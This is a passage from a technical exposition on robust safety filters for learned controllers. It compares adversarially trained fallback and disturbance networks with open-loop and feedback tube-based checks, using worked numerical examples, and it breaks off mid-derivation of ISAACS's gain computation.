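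The neural version alternates in the same way but is only approximate. It trains three networks on simulated steps, using the state, the input, the disturbance, the scores h and l, and the next state from each step.

- The value network Q(x, u, d) estimates the value of a state once both sides have acted. Training reduces its squared distance from the right-hand side of the discounted recursion, which a slowly updated copy of the same network supplies.
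- The fallback network maps a state to an input and adjusts its parameters to lower Q.
- The disturbance network maps a state to a disturbance in D and adjusts its parameters to raise Q.

None of these updates satisfies the conditions of the proof. The policy changes before the value network has finished evaluating it. An update that improves the fallback's behaviour in one state also changes it in others, where it may do harm. The disturbance network may also miss the worst disturbance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a negative learned value provides no guarantee, so they run a separate check online.

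### The disturbance as an opponent

Two networks trained against each other often cycle through the same strategies. For example, a fallback that has learned to resist pushes from the left may forget how to do so once the disturbance network switches to pushing from the right, and the disturbance network then switches back.

Hsu and colleagues designed ISAACS to prevent this. They first train the fallback without any disturbance, then train a disturbance against that fixed fallback, and finally train both together. The disturbance moves last in the recursion, and ISAACS imitates this by updating the disturbance and value networks several times for each update of the fallback, so the disturbance has time to adapt to the current fallback.

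The training method also keeps a leaderboard of past fallbacks and past disturbances. Periodically, the current pair joins the board and plays simulated games against the stored opponents, and the weakest policy on each side drops out once the board is full. Each training episode draws its disturbance from the board, favouring those that win most often, so the fallback has to keep beating old disturbances as well as the latest one.

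Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, put the idea of a faster disturbance on a mathematical footing. A toy game shows why speed matters. Reduce the fallback to a single number p and the disturbance to a number q, and let the score be

−p²/2 + pq − q²/4.

The fallback chooses p to minimize the score, and the disturbance chooses q to maximize it. The disturbance's best response is q = 2p, which makes the score p²/2, so the fallback's best choice is p = 0. But while q lags behind, the term −p²/2 pushes p away from zero. If p and q follow their gradients at the same rate, they spiral outwards, but they settle at zero if q is updated more than twice as fast as p.

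MAGICS gives the disturbance a higher learning rate for this reason. It also adjusts the value network's updates to account for how both policies will respond. Wang and colleagues prove that if training starts near a suitable equilibrium, some finite ratio of learning rates makes all three networks converge to it. However, nobody knows the required ratio in advance. The equilibrium is also only local, so small changes to the disturbance network can't strengthen its attack, but a completely different attack might be stronger. The theorem therefore explains why training converges but doesn't guarantee that the fallback is good.

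MAGICS did slightly better in the experiments. The researchers trained a four-legged robot with MAGICS and with ISAACS, using simulated forces of up to 50 newtons, and then pulled it by hand. With MAGICS it stayed up for 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, while with ISAACS it fell under a weaker pull. A single comparison using hand-applied forces is weak evidence. In simulated pendulum games using soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm behind ISAACS, the MAGICS controller beat the MAGICS disturbance 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.25% for a controller trained with equal learning rates and 51.5% for one trained with the faster disturbance but without the change to the value network. The last result doesn't fully fit the theory.

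*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train fallbacks for a two-player robot game with 62 observed quantities, and Seo and Bajcsy extend adversarial training to world models. *MADR* (2025) objects that ISAACS can be unstable or need too much data in complex settings, and that it is too cautious because it optimises the disturbance against a given fallback. The first objection is fair, but a safety guarantee requires optimising the disturbance this way, since a single policy has to withstand every disturbance.

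The ISAACS disturbance network receives the state but not the control input. This is enough for a fixed fallback, because the state determines its control input, but not for evaluating an arbitrary action from a task policy. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore give the disturbance network the control input as well, and train it further against controllers saved from several training runs. On a pendulum with two state variables, their learned safe set nearly matched the maximal one. The guarantee they prove for the learned disturbance is again local, and they recommend a separate verification step.

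### How often the networks are wrong

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated car with five state variables: two for position, plus speed, heading and steering angle. With so few variables, the problem can also be solved numerically on a grid of about 91 million cells, which takes up 0.7 gigabytes, while the learned value takes up 284 kilobytes. They ran the learned value and policies from every cell and compared the outcomes with the numerical solution.

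| Error | Rate | Out of which states |
|---|---|---|
| The learned value rates an unsafe state as safe | 1.4% | not specified |
| The learned value rates a safe state as unsafe | 20.4% | not specified |
| The learned fallback fails under the worst disturbance | 10.4% | truly safe states, where the numerical solution's controller succeeds |
| A simulated game against the learned disturbance wrongly predicts safety | 12% | states where the learned fallback fails under the worst disturbance |

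Hsu and colleagues report the first two figures as rates without giving the denominators, next to plots of a two-dimensional slice of the state space. If 1.4% is a share of all states, and a fifth of all states are unsafe, then the value is wrong for 7% of the unsafe ones. The 12% is a share of the fallback's failures, so those cases are a much smaller share of all states.

Of these errors, the 10.4% only makes the filter more conservative, because an exact check of this fallback would reject those states. But a filter that relied on the learned value, or simulated only the learned disturbance, would sometimes allow unsafe actions. ISAACS therefore uses the learned fallback to propose a path and checks that path against every disturbance in D.

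Hsu and colleagues (2021) found the same asymmetry. For a car with three state variables and no disturbance, the learned value had a false-success rate of 6.6%. Simulating the fallback's path brought this to zero, because a simulation with an exact model gives the path the car will follow. They then trained two cars against each other, an attacker trying to reach a target and a defender trying to catch it. From some of the states where simulation predicted that the attacker would get through, they tried 59,049 sequences of moves for the defender. In 33% of those states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. The learned defender had missed these sequences, partly because it chased the attacker when it should have blocked the way.

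### What the fallback should aim for

The fallback policy can be trained to return to the terminal set as fast as possible. This is the best objective in the one-dimensional example, where full braking is both the fastest and the safest response. It works less well when the fastest route runs close to an obstacle, because the check fails if an admissible disturbance could push the system into the obstacle, even when the nominal trajectory is safe. The designer also has to decide how heavily to penalise a crash relative to a slow return.

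Using a point moving between obstacles, Hsu and colleagues (2021) compared reach-avoid training with ordinary training on a sum of discounted rewards and penalties, which also favours early arrival. With a low crash penalty, ordinary training learned much more slowly. With a higher one, it found a similar set of safe states, but its paths often ran close to the obstacles. When the obstacles were thin, it failed to steer around them from a large central region. The reach-avoid value needs no penalty tuning because it directly includes the smallest distance to a violation, though that distance affects the value only when it is the larger of the two terms. Li and colleagues certified many more pendulum states with a reach-avoid fallback than with one trained for speed.

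A fallback can also aim only to avoid failure, as in ISAACS. MAGICS includes a target set in its problem definition but omits it from the robot's training loss. Such a fallback may stay safe without ever returning to the terminal set. At x = 0.7, an input of −0.24 holds the state at 0.7 against the worst disturbance, and this scores as well as full braking under an avoid-only objective. A filter that requires the path to end in the terminal set would reject it. Without that requirement, the filter guarantees safety only for a limited number of steps, which may be of little use. From x = 0.76, for example, full braking keeps the state below 0.82 for ten steps, but no controller can guarantee safety from there indefinitely.

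Reach-avoid training depends on a target where the system can stay. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot jumping across a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, with a filter trained only to avoid failure, the robot left its hind legs on the starting side. With a reach-avoid filter it jumped across but failed to land safely, because the training objective only required it to enter the target region. The paper's method first computes the part of the target where the robot can remain safe indefinitely, then trains the filter to reach that part. With this filter the real robot jumped, landed and stayed up. A terminal set with a proven terminal controller already lets the system stay, but a region that only looks safe may not.

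*LEAP-CBF* (2026) rates each state by the least total effort a disturbance would need to make the fallback fail. Because effort adds up over time, ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it without the minima and maxima of the reach-avoid recursion. The guarantee lasts until the disturbance has used up a fixed effort budget. It therefore suits occasional gusts better than an unmodelled slope, which pushes constantly and would eventually exhaust any budget.

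### Leaving some force for corrections

A fallback policy trained to minimize value tends to use full force, because when the input enters the model linearly, the best input usually lies at one of its limits. Control engineers call this bang-bang control. Discounting strengthens the tendency by rewarding an early return.

A fallback policy that plans to use full force is a problem if the filter relies on a tracking controller to steer the real system back to the nominal trajectory. Suppose the fallback plans u = −0.25 at every step and the disturbance is always +0.1. The real state is then 0.1 above the nominal one after the first step, 0.22 after the second and 0.364 after the third. The tracking controller needs a more negative input to close the gap, but −0.25 is already the limit. Li and colleagues require the planned input plus the largest possible correction to stay within the limits.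 Their tracking controller is linear, so it corrects equally in both directions, and the only correction it can make when the plan uses full force is zero. ISAACS imposes the same requirement and scales down the corrections to meet it.

A designer can avoid this by training the fallback with tighter limits than the actuators have. In the one-dimensional example, a deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.12 before the next disturbance arrives, so a tracking controller that cancels each deviation in the next step needs up to 0.12 of the available 0.25. This leaves 0.13 for the fallback to plan with. The tracking controller uses the rest, which would be wasted if the fallback faced the disturbance alone.

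With a force of 0.13, the fallback can bring the nominal state back only from below 0.65. But there is no deviation to correct in the first step, so the fallback can brake with full force, which takes every state below 0.75 to one below 0.65. With a long enough horizon, the check can therefore still certify every state below 0.75, even if the fallback holds almost half its force in reserve after the first step.

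## Checking every disturbance with the planned inputs held fixed

Once the fallback policy has produced a nominal trajectory, the filter has to check it against every disturbance realisation. Li and colleagues name two methods, and the more direct one holds the planned inputs fixed. This open-loop check tests whether applying those inputs in order, without adjusting them as the state changes, keeps the system safe whatever the disturbance.

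A fallback policy normally reacts to the measured state, but it can't do so when its inputs are frozen. The certificate covers only the recorded inputs. If a filter approved a plan this way and then ran the fallback network on the measured state, the network could choose different inputs, which the certificate would not cover.

### How the deviations grow

Let z_k be the nominal state at step k and e_k = x_k − z_k the deviation of the real state from it. In a linear system, x' = Ax + Bu + w, the prediction and the real system receive the same inputs, so the inputs cancel and leave e_{k+1} = A e_k + w_k. The set E_k of all possible deviations therefore follows

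E_{k+1} = A_k E_k ⊕ D_k, starting from E_0 = {0}.

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum of two sets, which contains every sum of one element from each set. For example, [−0.12, 0.12] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.22, 0.22]. The worst cases add up because the next disturbance can push in the same direction as all the earlier ones.

The check passes if z_k + e satisfies every constraint for every e in E_k, and if the last of these sets lies inside the terminal set. For a constraint row H_j this means

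H_j z_k + max over e in E_k of H_j e ≤ h_j.

*Riccati-ZORO* (2025), which presents an algorithm for robust predictive control, calls the margin in the middle a "backoff". For a linear system with a fixed D, the backoffs depend on neither the state nor the plan, so engineers can compute them before deployment. During operation the filter only compares the nominal trajectory with slightly tighter limits, which takes almost no time.

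For a nonlinear system, A_k is the derivative of the model at the nominal state, and D_k has to cover the linearisation error as well as the disturbance. Li and colleagues bound that error by a curvature constant times the square of the largest deviation, so a wide E_k also widens D_k. If curvature added 0.5e² to the bound in the one-dimensional example, the deviation after six steps would be 2.02 instead of 0.99.

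### Boxes and zonotopes

E_k is an interval when there is only one state variable, but with several the exact set is usually a polytope that gains faces at every step, and computing it soon becomes too slow for a control cycle. Storing one interval per variable takes much less computation, but the resulting box can't represent a rotated set exactly. If A_k rotates the state by 45 degrees and there is no disturbance, each step needs a new upright box around the rotated one, 41% wider than the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, and the stored box is sixteen times too wide.

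Zonotopes avoid this. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g_1, …, g_m, called generators, and contains every point

c + b_1 g_1 + … + b_m g_m, with each b_i between −1 and 1.

The filter applies A_k by multiplying the centre and every generator by it. It forms the Minkowski sum with another zonotope by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact, and the largest value of H_j over the set is H_j c + |H_j g_1| + … + |H_j g_m|. With twelve disturbance generators per step, the list grows to 300 entries after 25 steps, which is still manageable. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) stores its tubes in this form. *Riccati-ZORO* uses ellipsoids, which need only one matrix per step. However, the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so a sound check has to enclose it in a larger one.

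Better storage only removes the error that the representation adds. It does nothing about the growth in the true set of deviations.

### What the check certifies in the one-dimensional example

In the one-dimensional system, x' = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the largest possible deviation after k steps is

0.5(1.2^k − 1).

The nominal trajectory has to end far enough inside the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.25 to leave room for it.

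| Horizon | Largest final deviation | Where the nominal state must end | Certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1 | \|z\| ≤ 0.15 | \|x\| ≤ 0.333 |
| 2 steps | 0.22 | \|z\| ≤ 0.03 | \|x\| ≤ 0.403 |
| 3 steps | 0.364 | impossible | empty |
| 10 steps | 2.6 | impossible | empty |

Two steps of full braking take a state x to 1.44x − 0.55, which is at most 0.03 when x is at most 0.403. With three or more steps, the check certifies no state, because the set of deviations is wider than the terminal set. It rejects even the origin, where the terminal controller could hold the system forever.

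These figures assume the best possible input sequence, so training the fallback further would not improve them. Lengthening the horizon doesn't help either. A filter that tried every horizon and accepted whichever worked would still certify only 54% of the maximal safe set, and the terminal set alone accounts for most of that. The fastest guaranteed return from x = 0.7 takes 13 steps, but the check fails after two.

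Holding the planned inputs fixed also raises the override rate. At x = 0.3, an ideal filter would pass every input the actuator can produce, because none of them can carry the next state beyond 0.75. The two-step check passes only inputs between −0.25 and about −0.127, even if the fallback picks the best second input, so it would override a task policy that applied zero input.

### One plan for every disturbance

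It's easiest to see what has gone wrong by starting at x = 0.7 and braking fully at every step.

| Step | x with w = +0.1 | x with w = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.678 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.664 | −0.064 |
| 4 | 0.646 | −0.427 |
| 5 | 0.626 | −0.863 |
| 6 | 0.601 | −1.385 |

If the disturbance pushes upwards, the controller has to keep braking for all 13 steps. If it pushes downwards, the state is inside the terminal set after two steps, and continued braking drives it past the opposite limit by step six. No fixed list of inputs handles both cases, but any controller that measures the state can do so by braking only until the state reaches the terminal set.

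So the open-loop check requires more than safety does. It tests whether

there is an input sequence u₀, u₁, … such that, for every disturbance sequence, the path is safe,

whereas the maximal safe set needs only a policy, which may choose each input after seeing the current state. The measured state even reveals the last disturbance exactly, since w_k = x_{k+1} − 1.2x_k − u_k. The open-loop check ignores this and assumes that the controller learns nothing as it goes along.

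This error only makes the check conservative. A fixed list of inputs is a policy that ignores the state, so every state the check certifies belongs to the maximal safe set. Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, study plans in which each input is a fixed part plus a linear function of past disturbances. Setting the linear part to zero gives an open-loop plan, so every state with a valid open-loop plan also has a valid plan of this kind. They prove this but don't measure how many states feedback adds.

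Sometimes every state that can be kept safe requires inputs that respond to the disturbance. *Robust Control Policies given Formal Specifications in Uncertain Environments* (2017) gives an example in which the safe region moves left or right with a disturbance w_k between −1 and 1. No fixed input sequence keeps the system inside the region for every disturbance, but the rule u_k = w_k does. The example slightly overstates the benefit of responding to the disturbance, because the controller has to know w_k when it chooses u_k, which the definition of the maximal safe set doesn't allow.

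### How predictive control brought feedback into the prediction

The same problem came up decades ago in min-max predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans the inputs that give the best result under the worst disturbance. When the plan is a single input sequence, it has to suit every disturbance. In *Reducing conservativeness in predictive control of constrained systems with disturbances*, Bemporad (1998) identified this open-loop prediction as one of the main reasons such controllers were too cautious, since the uncertainty grows along the horizon. Bemporad's remedy was to let the optimiser choose a feedback gain along with the inputs, so that the prediction includes some reaction to disturbances.

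Scokaert and Mayne's *Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems*, also from 1998, went further by planning a separate input sequence for every extreme disturbance realisation. Two sequences must agree for as long as their disturbances have led to the same state, because the controller can't yet distinguish the two cases. This removes the logical fault but takes a lot of computation. With two extreme disturbances per step, the 13 steps from x = 0.7 give 8,192 realisations. Goulart and Kerrigan wrote in 2005 that the existing solutions to the general feedback problem were exponentially complex or intractable online, which is why many researchers settled for simple linear feedback.

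The 2025 survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* still warns that planning one fixed sequence can quickly give "unrealistically conservative uncertainty predictions". *Once upon a time step* (2023) extends the criticism to classical tube methods, which it also calls "open-loop". It argues that constraints need not be enforced along the whole predicted path, because a predictive controller replans at every step and the constraints hold as long as each new planning problem has a solution. This is reasonable for controllers that replan, but a shielding filter needs a complete plan for returning to safety before it allows an action.

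### How large the gap is

Li and colleagues reject the open-loop check because the set of possible trajectories can grow very large, "resulting in misleadingly small safe sets". They don't measure this effect, and all the certified sets in their pendulum experiment come from checks with feedback.

A rough estimate from their parameters suggests that an open-loop check over their full horizon would reject a pendulum that is already standing still at the target. The pendulum is unstable when upright, and small errors there grow by a factor of about 48 every second. The horizon is 25 steps of 0.05 seconds. The disturbances are at most 0.01 on the rate of change of the angle and 0.01 on that of the angular velocity, with a further term that vanishes when the motor is off. If both push constantly in the same direction, an upright pendulum under zero planned torque is moving at about 0.79 radians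 per second by the end of the horizon, which exceeds the terminal set's limit of 0.5.

Lee and Borrelli (2024), in *Fast Stochastic MPC using Affine Disturbance Feedback Gains Learned Offline*, compare open-loop planning with planning that includes feedback. They simulate a car that must stay roughly 10 to 16 metres behind another car whose speed varies at random, planning five steps of 0.2 seconds ahead. With the lead car starting at 20 metres, the open-loop planner found no feasible plan from any of the starting states they tried, while the feedback planner found plans from some of them. With the lead car starting at 21 metres, the open-loop planner found plans from some states, but fewer than the feedback planner did.

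The difference between the results at 20 and 21 metres probably means little in itself. The constraints depend only on speeds and on the gap between the cars, so moving the lead car by a metre should shift the feasible region, not create one. The empty region may only reflect which starting positions were tested. Comparing the planners within each setting is more informative, and the feedback planner did better in both. It also lowered the average running cost, which penalises speed errors and acceleration, from 84.09 to 56.02 in one setting and from 128.16 to 49.96 in the other. However, it took longer to run. With 100 sampled disturbance sequences, the feedback planner needed 0.12 to 0.15 seconds per step, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the open-loop planner.

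This is evidence that the gap matters over a horizon of only one second, in a system whose errors don't grow exponentially. But Lee and Borrelli allow violations with a small probability and test sampled disturbances, and their planner is not a safety filter. They also show the feasible regions only as plots and don't report their size. So they don't measure the gap for a realistic filter that has to withstand every disturbance.

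### When fixed inputs are good enough

The check can use a longer horizon when disturbances are smaller. In the one-dimensional example, the deviations after N steps fit inside the terminal set as long as 5w_max(1.2^N − 1) is at most 0.25. Up to that limit, a longer horizon enlarges the certified set.

| Bound w_max | Longest usable horizon | Certified set | Maximal safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 steps | \|x\| ≤ 1 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
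| 0.02 | 6 steps | \|x\| ≤ 0.849 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 steps | \|x\| ≤ 0.566 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 steps | \|x\| ≤ 0.403 | \|x\| ≤ 0.75 |

The check misses none of the safe states with a disturbance bound of 0.01, but it misses 15% of them with a bound of 0.02. The bound therefore has to be small relative to how fast deviations grow over the time the system needs to return.

A larger terminal set allows more disturbance-induced spread in the final state. The gentler controller u = −x/2 has the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.5. With this set, the check can use three steps even at w_max = 0.1, and it certifies |x| ≤ 0.605.

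Contracting dynamics, in which deviations shrink by themselves, help for a different reason. If the factor were 0.5 instead of 1.2, the deviation could never exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and it would fit inside the original terminal set for any horizon. But the contraction has to be strong enough. With a factor of 0.8, the bound exceeds a terminal set of 0.25 after four steps and eventually levels off at 0.5.

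Fixed inputs also suffice when the same response is best against every disturbance. Suppose the car approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², but an unmodelled slope may reduce that braking by up to 1 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance is 6²/(2 × 4) = 4.5 metres, and braking fully for 1.5 seconds stops the car within that distance on every slope. On a flat road the car stops sooner and stays still, because brakes don't push a stationary car backwards. No feedback controller could guarantee a shorter distance, so the open-loop check loses nothing for emergency braking in a straight line, provided the model keeps the car stationary once it stops. In steering, the best response depends on the disturbance, since a correction to the left makes a push to the left worse.

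### Passing the set through the fallback policy

A filter could avoid freezing the inputs by predicting how the fallback itself would react. It would start with a set of states, work out every input the fallback could choose in that set, and compute every possible next state:

X_{k+1} ⊇ { f(x, π(x), d) : x in X_k, d in D }.

This includes feedback, because the input π(x) changes with the state. In the one-dimensional example, following the exact sets under a full-braking fallback gives the same certified set as before, up to 0.75, because each path brakes only until it reaches the terminal set.

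van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, build their filter on a prediction of this kind. It follows the system under a backup controller that engineers have verified beforehand, and the equation for how errors spread includes that controller's response. Their uncertainty lies in the measured state, not in a disturbance: they draw an envelope around the path predicted from the estimated state and require the whole envelope to be safe. They also use "open-loop" for predictions that ignore future measurements when updating the state estimate, which is a different matter from fixing the inputs.

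With a neural fallback, the set of inputs is hard to compute. A network has no simple formula for its outputs over a whole region, so the filter has to enclose them in a larger set, and a crude enclosure can undo the benefit of feedback. Suppose the network has learned u = −x and the state lies somewhere in |x| ≤ 0.2. The next state is then 0.2x + w, which is at most 0.14 in size. But if the filter keeps only the bound |u| ≤ 0.2, it has to allow for x and u pushing in the same direction, and its bound on the next state becomes 0.24 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.54. This is worse than the bound of 0.34 from holding the input at zero.

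Tighter methods either enclose the network's output between two linear functions of the state, which preserves most of the link between x and u, or split the region into smaller pieces and treat each separately. Both need more computation in every control cycle, and any slack left in one step's enclosure carries into the next step as if it were real uncertainty.

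## Checking every disturbance with a tracking controller added

A neural fallback reacts to disturbances, but its reaction is hard to bound over a whole region of states. The reaction of a linear controller is easy to bound. Many filters therefore take the nominal trajectory from the fallback and add a linear tracking controller that steers the real system back towards it:

u = v_k + K_k(x − z_k).

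Here v_k is the planned input, z_k the nominal state and K_k a matrix of gains. The controller adds to the planned input a correction proportional to the state's deviation from the nominal trajectory, so the correction is zero when the system is on that trajectory.

The nominal state follows z_{k+1} = A_k z_k + B_k v_k. Subtracting this from the real step leaves

e_{k+1} = (A_k + B_k K_k) e_k + w_k.

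With the inputs held fixed, A_k alone determined how deviations grew. A well-chosen gain makes them shrink from step to step, even if the system itself is unstable. The tube is now

E_{k+1} = (A_k + B_k K_k) E_k ⊕ D_k, starting from E_0 = {0},

and the check passes if three conditions hold for every deviation e in the tube:

- z_k + e satisfies the state constraints at every step;
- v_k + K_k e stays within the input limits at every step;
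- z_T + e lies in the terminal set at the end of the horizon T.

Engineers call this constraint tightening, because the nominal trajectory has to satisfy stricter limits than the real one. The nominal state must lie in X ⊖ E_k, the set of points that stay in X when any e in E_k is added. The planned inputs must lie in U ⊖ K_k E_k, where U is the set of inputs the actuators can produce. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) states the same three conditions for a backup trajectory in continuous time.

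Unlike the open-loop check, this check tightens the input limits on the nominal trajectory, because feedback corrections need part of the actuators' range. The tightening doesn't affect the task policy's proposed action, since there is no deviation to correct in the first step.

### What feedback adds in the one-dimensional example

In the system x' = 1.2x + u + w, a gain of K = −0.7 reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5. The largest deviation after k steps is then

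0.2(1 − 0.5^k),

which never exceeds 0.2 and so always fits inside the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.25. Corrections need at most 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the available 0.25. The planned input may use 0.25 in the first step, 0.18 in the second and 0.145 in the third, and the limit then falls towards 0.11.

If the plan makes the best use of these limits, the check certifies every state up to 0.75 − 0.5/1.2^T.

| Horizon T | Inputs held fixed | Tracking with K = −0.7 |
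|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | \|x\| ≤ 0.403 | \|x\| ≤ 0.403 |
| 5 steps | empty | \|x\| ≤ 0.549 |
| 10 steps | empty | \|x\| ≤ 0.669 |
| 20 steps | empty | \|x\| ≤ 0.737 |

Feedback doesn't help with a two-step horizon, because the open-loop tube still fits inside the terminal set. It helps by allowing longer horizons. With twenty steps, the check with feedback certifies 98% of the maximal safe set, compared with 54% for the best open-loop check.

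The next table starts from x = 0.7, where one fixed plan could not handle disturbances in both directions.

| Step | Nominal state | x with w = +0.1 | x with w = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.678 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.489 | 0.664 | 0.314 |
| 6 | 0.404 | 0.601 | 0.207 |
| 13 | 0.015 | 0.215 | −0.185 |

When the disturbance pushes upwards, the plan and the correction add up to full braking at every step, so the third column is the same as the one for fixed inputs. When it pushes downwards, the correction cancels part of the planned braking, and the state after six steps is 0.207 instead of the −1.385 reached with fixed inputs.

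This also explains why the certified sets are so large. The tracking controller always responds with full braking to the disturbance that threatens the upper limit, and no controller can do better. The check therefore certifies exactly the states from which some controller can guarantee reaching the terminal set in T steps. With several state variables, a linear controller is rarely this good, because the best response to a push towards one limit may be a poor response to a push towards another.

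The override rate also falls. At x = 0.3, the twenty-step check passes every input the actuator can produce, as the ideal filter does, while the two-step open-loop check rejects anything above −0.127. At x = 0.7, the twenty-step check passes inputs from −0.25 to about −0.206, and the ideal filter passes them up to −0.19.

### Weak gains and greedy plans

A gain can stabilise the system and still be too weak for the check to pass. With K = −0.3, the growth factor is 0.9, and the largest deviation is 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three. The third deviation no longer fits in the terminal set, so the check fails from the third step on, just as it does without tracking. The tube fits at every horizon only if the gain is at least as strong as −0.6. All gains between −0.6 and −1.2 certify the same states.

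Even with a strong gain, the check fails if the fallback plans full braking and leaves no input for corrections. Training the fallback with a permanently lower braking limit is a crude remedy. With K = −0.7, a fallback that never plans more than 0.11 after the first step is certified only up to 0.667, however long the horizon, because it also brakes less in the early steps, when the tube is still narrow and corrections need less input. A better method is to let the fallback output full braking and reduce it at each step to what the corrections leave free, which recovers the full 0.75 − 0.5/1.2^T. But this requires knowing the gains and the tube before the rollout. ISAACS computes them afterwards, so it weakens the gains instead. If the plan brakes fully throughout, the gains shrink to zero after the first step, and the check certifies only up to the open-loop limit of 0.403.

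### From predictive control to safety certification

Researchers in predictive control developed the tube to avoid planning separately for every disturbance realisation. *Robust model predictive control using tubes* (Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues, 2004) constructs tubes for linear systems with a method whose computation grows only linearly with the horizon.

Many later designs simplify the tube further by using the same cross-section at every step, a set Ω that the deviation never leaves under any disturbance in D. For the one-dimensional system with K = −0.7, Ω is the interval |e| ≤ 0.2. Engineers can compute Ω and the tightened limits once, before deployment.

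A tube with a constant cross-section would be needlessly conservative if the nominal trajectory had to start at the measured state, because the deviation there is zero. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, let the optimiser choose the nominal starting state as well, provided the measured state lies in the tube around it. In the example, a twenty-step check with a constant tube certifies |x| ≤ 0.737 with a free starting state, but only |x| ≤ 0.537 if the nominal trajectory must start at the measured state.

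The correction doesn't have to be linear either. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) uses a piecewise linear correction, which gives a smaller cross-section than earlier linear designs. Its example is a point mass with disturbances of up to 0.5 on each of its two states. The corrections cancel each disturbance completely within five steps and need an input of up to 0.88, out of the 2.4 available.

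These controllers pursued a goal of their own, such as driving the state to the origin. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, turned the method into a filter for any learned controller. Their optimiser looks for a nominal trajectory z₀, …, z_N with inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1} that makes the applied input

ũ = v₀ + K(x − z₀)

as close as possible to the task policy's proposal. The nominal trajectory must satisfy the tightened limits and end in the terminal set shrunk by Ω. If the optimiser can match the proposal exactly, the action passes. As in other predictive filters, the search replaces a fixed fallback policy. For a linear system with polytopic limits the problem is convex and standard solvers handle it quickly.

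In the one-dimensional example, the constant tube certifies the same states as the growing tube but passes fewer actions. At x = 0.3, with twenty steps, the filter with the constant tube replaces any proposal above about +0.15, while the growing tube passes everything up to +0.25. The constant tube is stricter because the formula for ũ ties the first input to a nominal state that must itself be recoverable under the tightened limits.

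Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the scheme on a simulated mass-spring-damper system, using a model whose parameters were 20% off. They fitted an elliptical Ω directly to 600 random measurements of the model's error instead of specifying a disturbance set. The resulting tube is wide. Corrections need up to 1.39 of the available 2.5, and the lower velocity limit for the nominal trajectory tightens from −0.4 to about −0.11. The filter still left the learning signal unchanged over much of the state space, modifying it only near the edge of the certified set. They put the probability that Ω covers every disturbance at 0.97, since random samples can show that exceptions are rare but not that there are none.

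They also enlarge the terminal set with states from which the optimiser has already found a plan. For a linear system, the set can safely include the convex hull of these states, because a weighted average of two valid plans is also valid. The filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues has no such guarantee because its models are nonlinear.

### One number for the whole tube

For nonlinear systems, researchers often replace the sets E_k with a single number. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, assume that some tracking policy reduces a squared measure of the deviation by a factor ρ in every step. They then tighten all limits by the fraction

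ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

With √ρ = 0.5, this has the same form as the tube in the one-dimensional example. It is fast to compute, but the filter has to tighten every limit by the same fraction. In the example, a deviation of 0.1 takes up 10% of the state limit, 28% of the input limit and 40% of the terminal set, so the filter would have to tighten all three by 40%.

The filter never computes the tracking policy. The proof requires only that one exist, which guarantees that the next planning problem has a solution. Because that problem is nonconvex, a solver can still miss the solution. The guarantee also holds only with a probability the designer chooses, because the model comes from data.

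The square root in the formula matters. A squared deviation that shrinks by a factor ρ corresponds to a deviation that shrinks by √ρ. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) designs a tube for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, and its gain guarantees a factor of 0.815 for the squared deviation. Its tube recursion then applies 0.815 to the deviation itself:

δ_{i+1} = 0.815 δ_i + δ_1.

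Read literally, this means the tube would level off at 5.4 times the first disturbance. The stated condition only supports a factor of √0.815 ≈ 0.90, which gives a limit of about 10.3 times. The same mistake in the one-dimensional example would give a tube of 0.133 instead of 0.2, and the filter would certify states using a tube that the real system can leave.

### The ISAACS runtime check

ISAACS combines a learned fallback with a growing tube. For Hsu and colleagues' simulated car, the disturbance set contains a bounded error in the rate of change of each state variable. The filter runs five steps in every control cycle.

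It first computes the nominal states z_k and inputs v_k, running the learned fallback for H steps after the proposed action.

Next it linearises the model at each point of this trajectory. The derivatives with respect to the state, the input and the disturbance show how a small change in each affects the next state. These derivatives vary along the trajectory because steering has more effect at high speed than at low speed.

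The filter then computes the gains. A network trained to avoid failure has no particular tendency to return to a given path, so ISAACS uses a time-varying linear-quadratic regulator, with a weight matrix Q for deviations and R for corrections. The computation starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards:

K_k = −(R + B_kᵀ P_{k+1} B_k)⁻¹ B_kᵀ P_{k+1} A_k,

P_k = Q + A_kᵀ P_{k+1} (A_k + B_k K_k).

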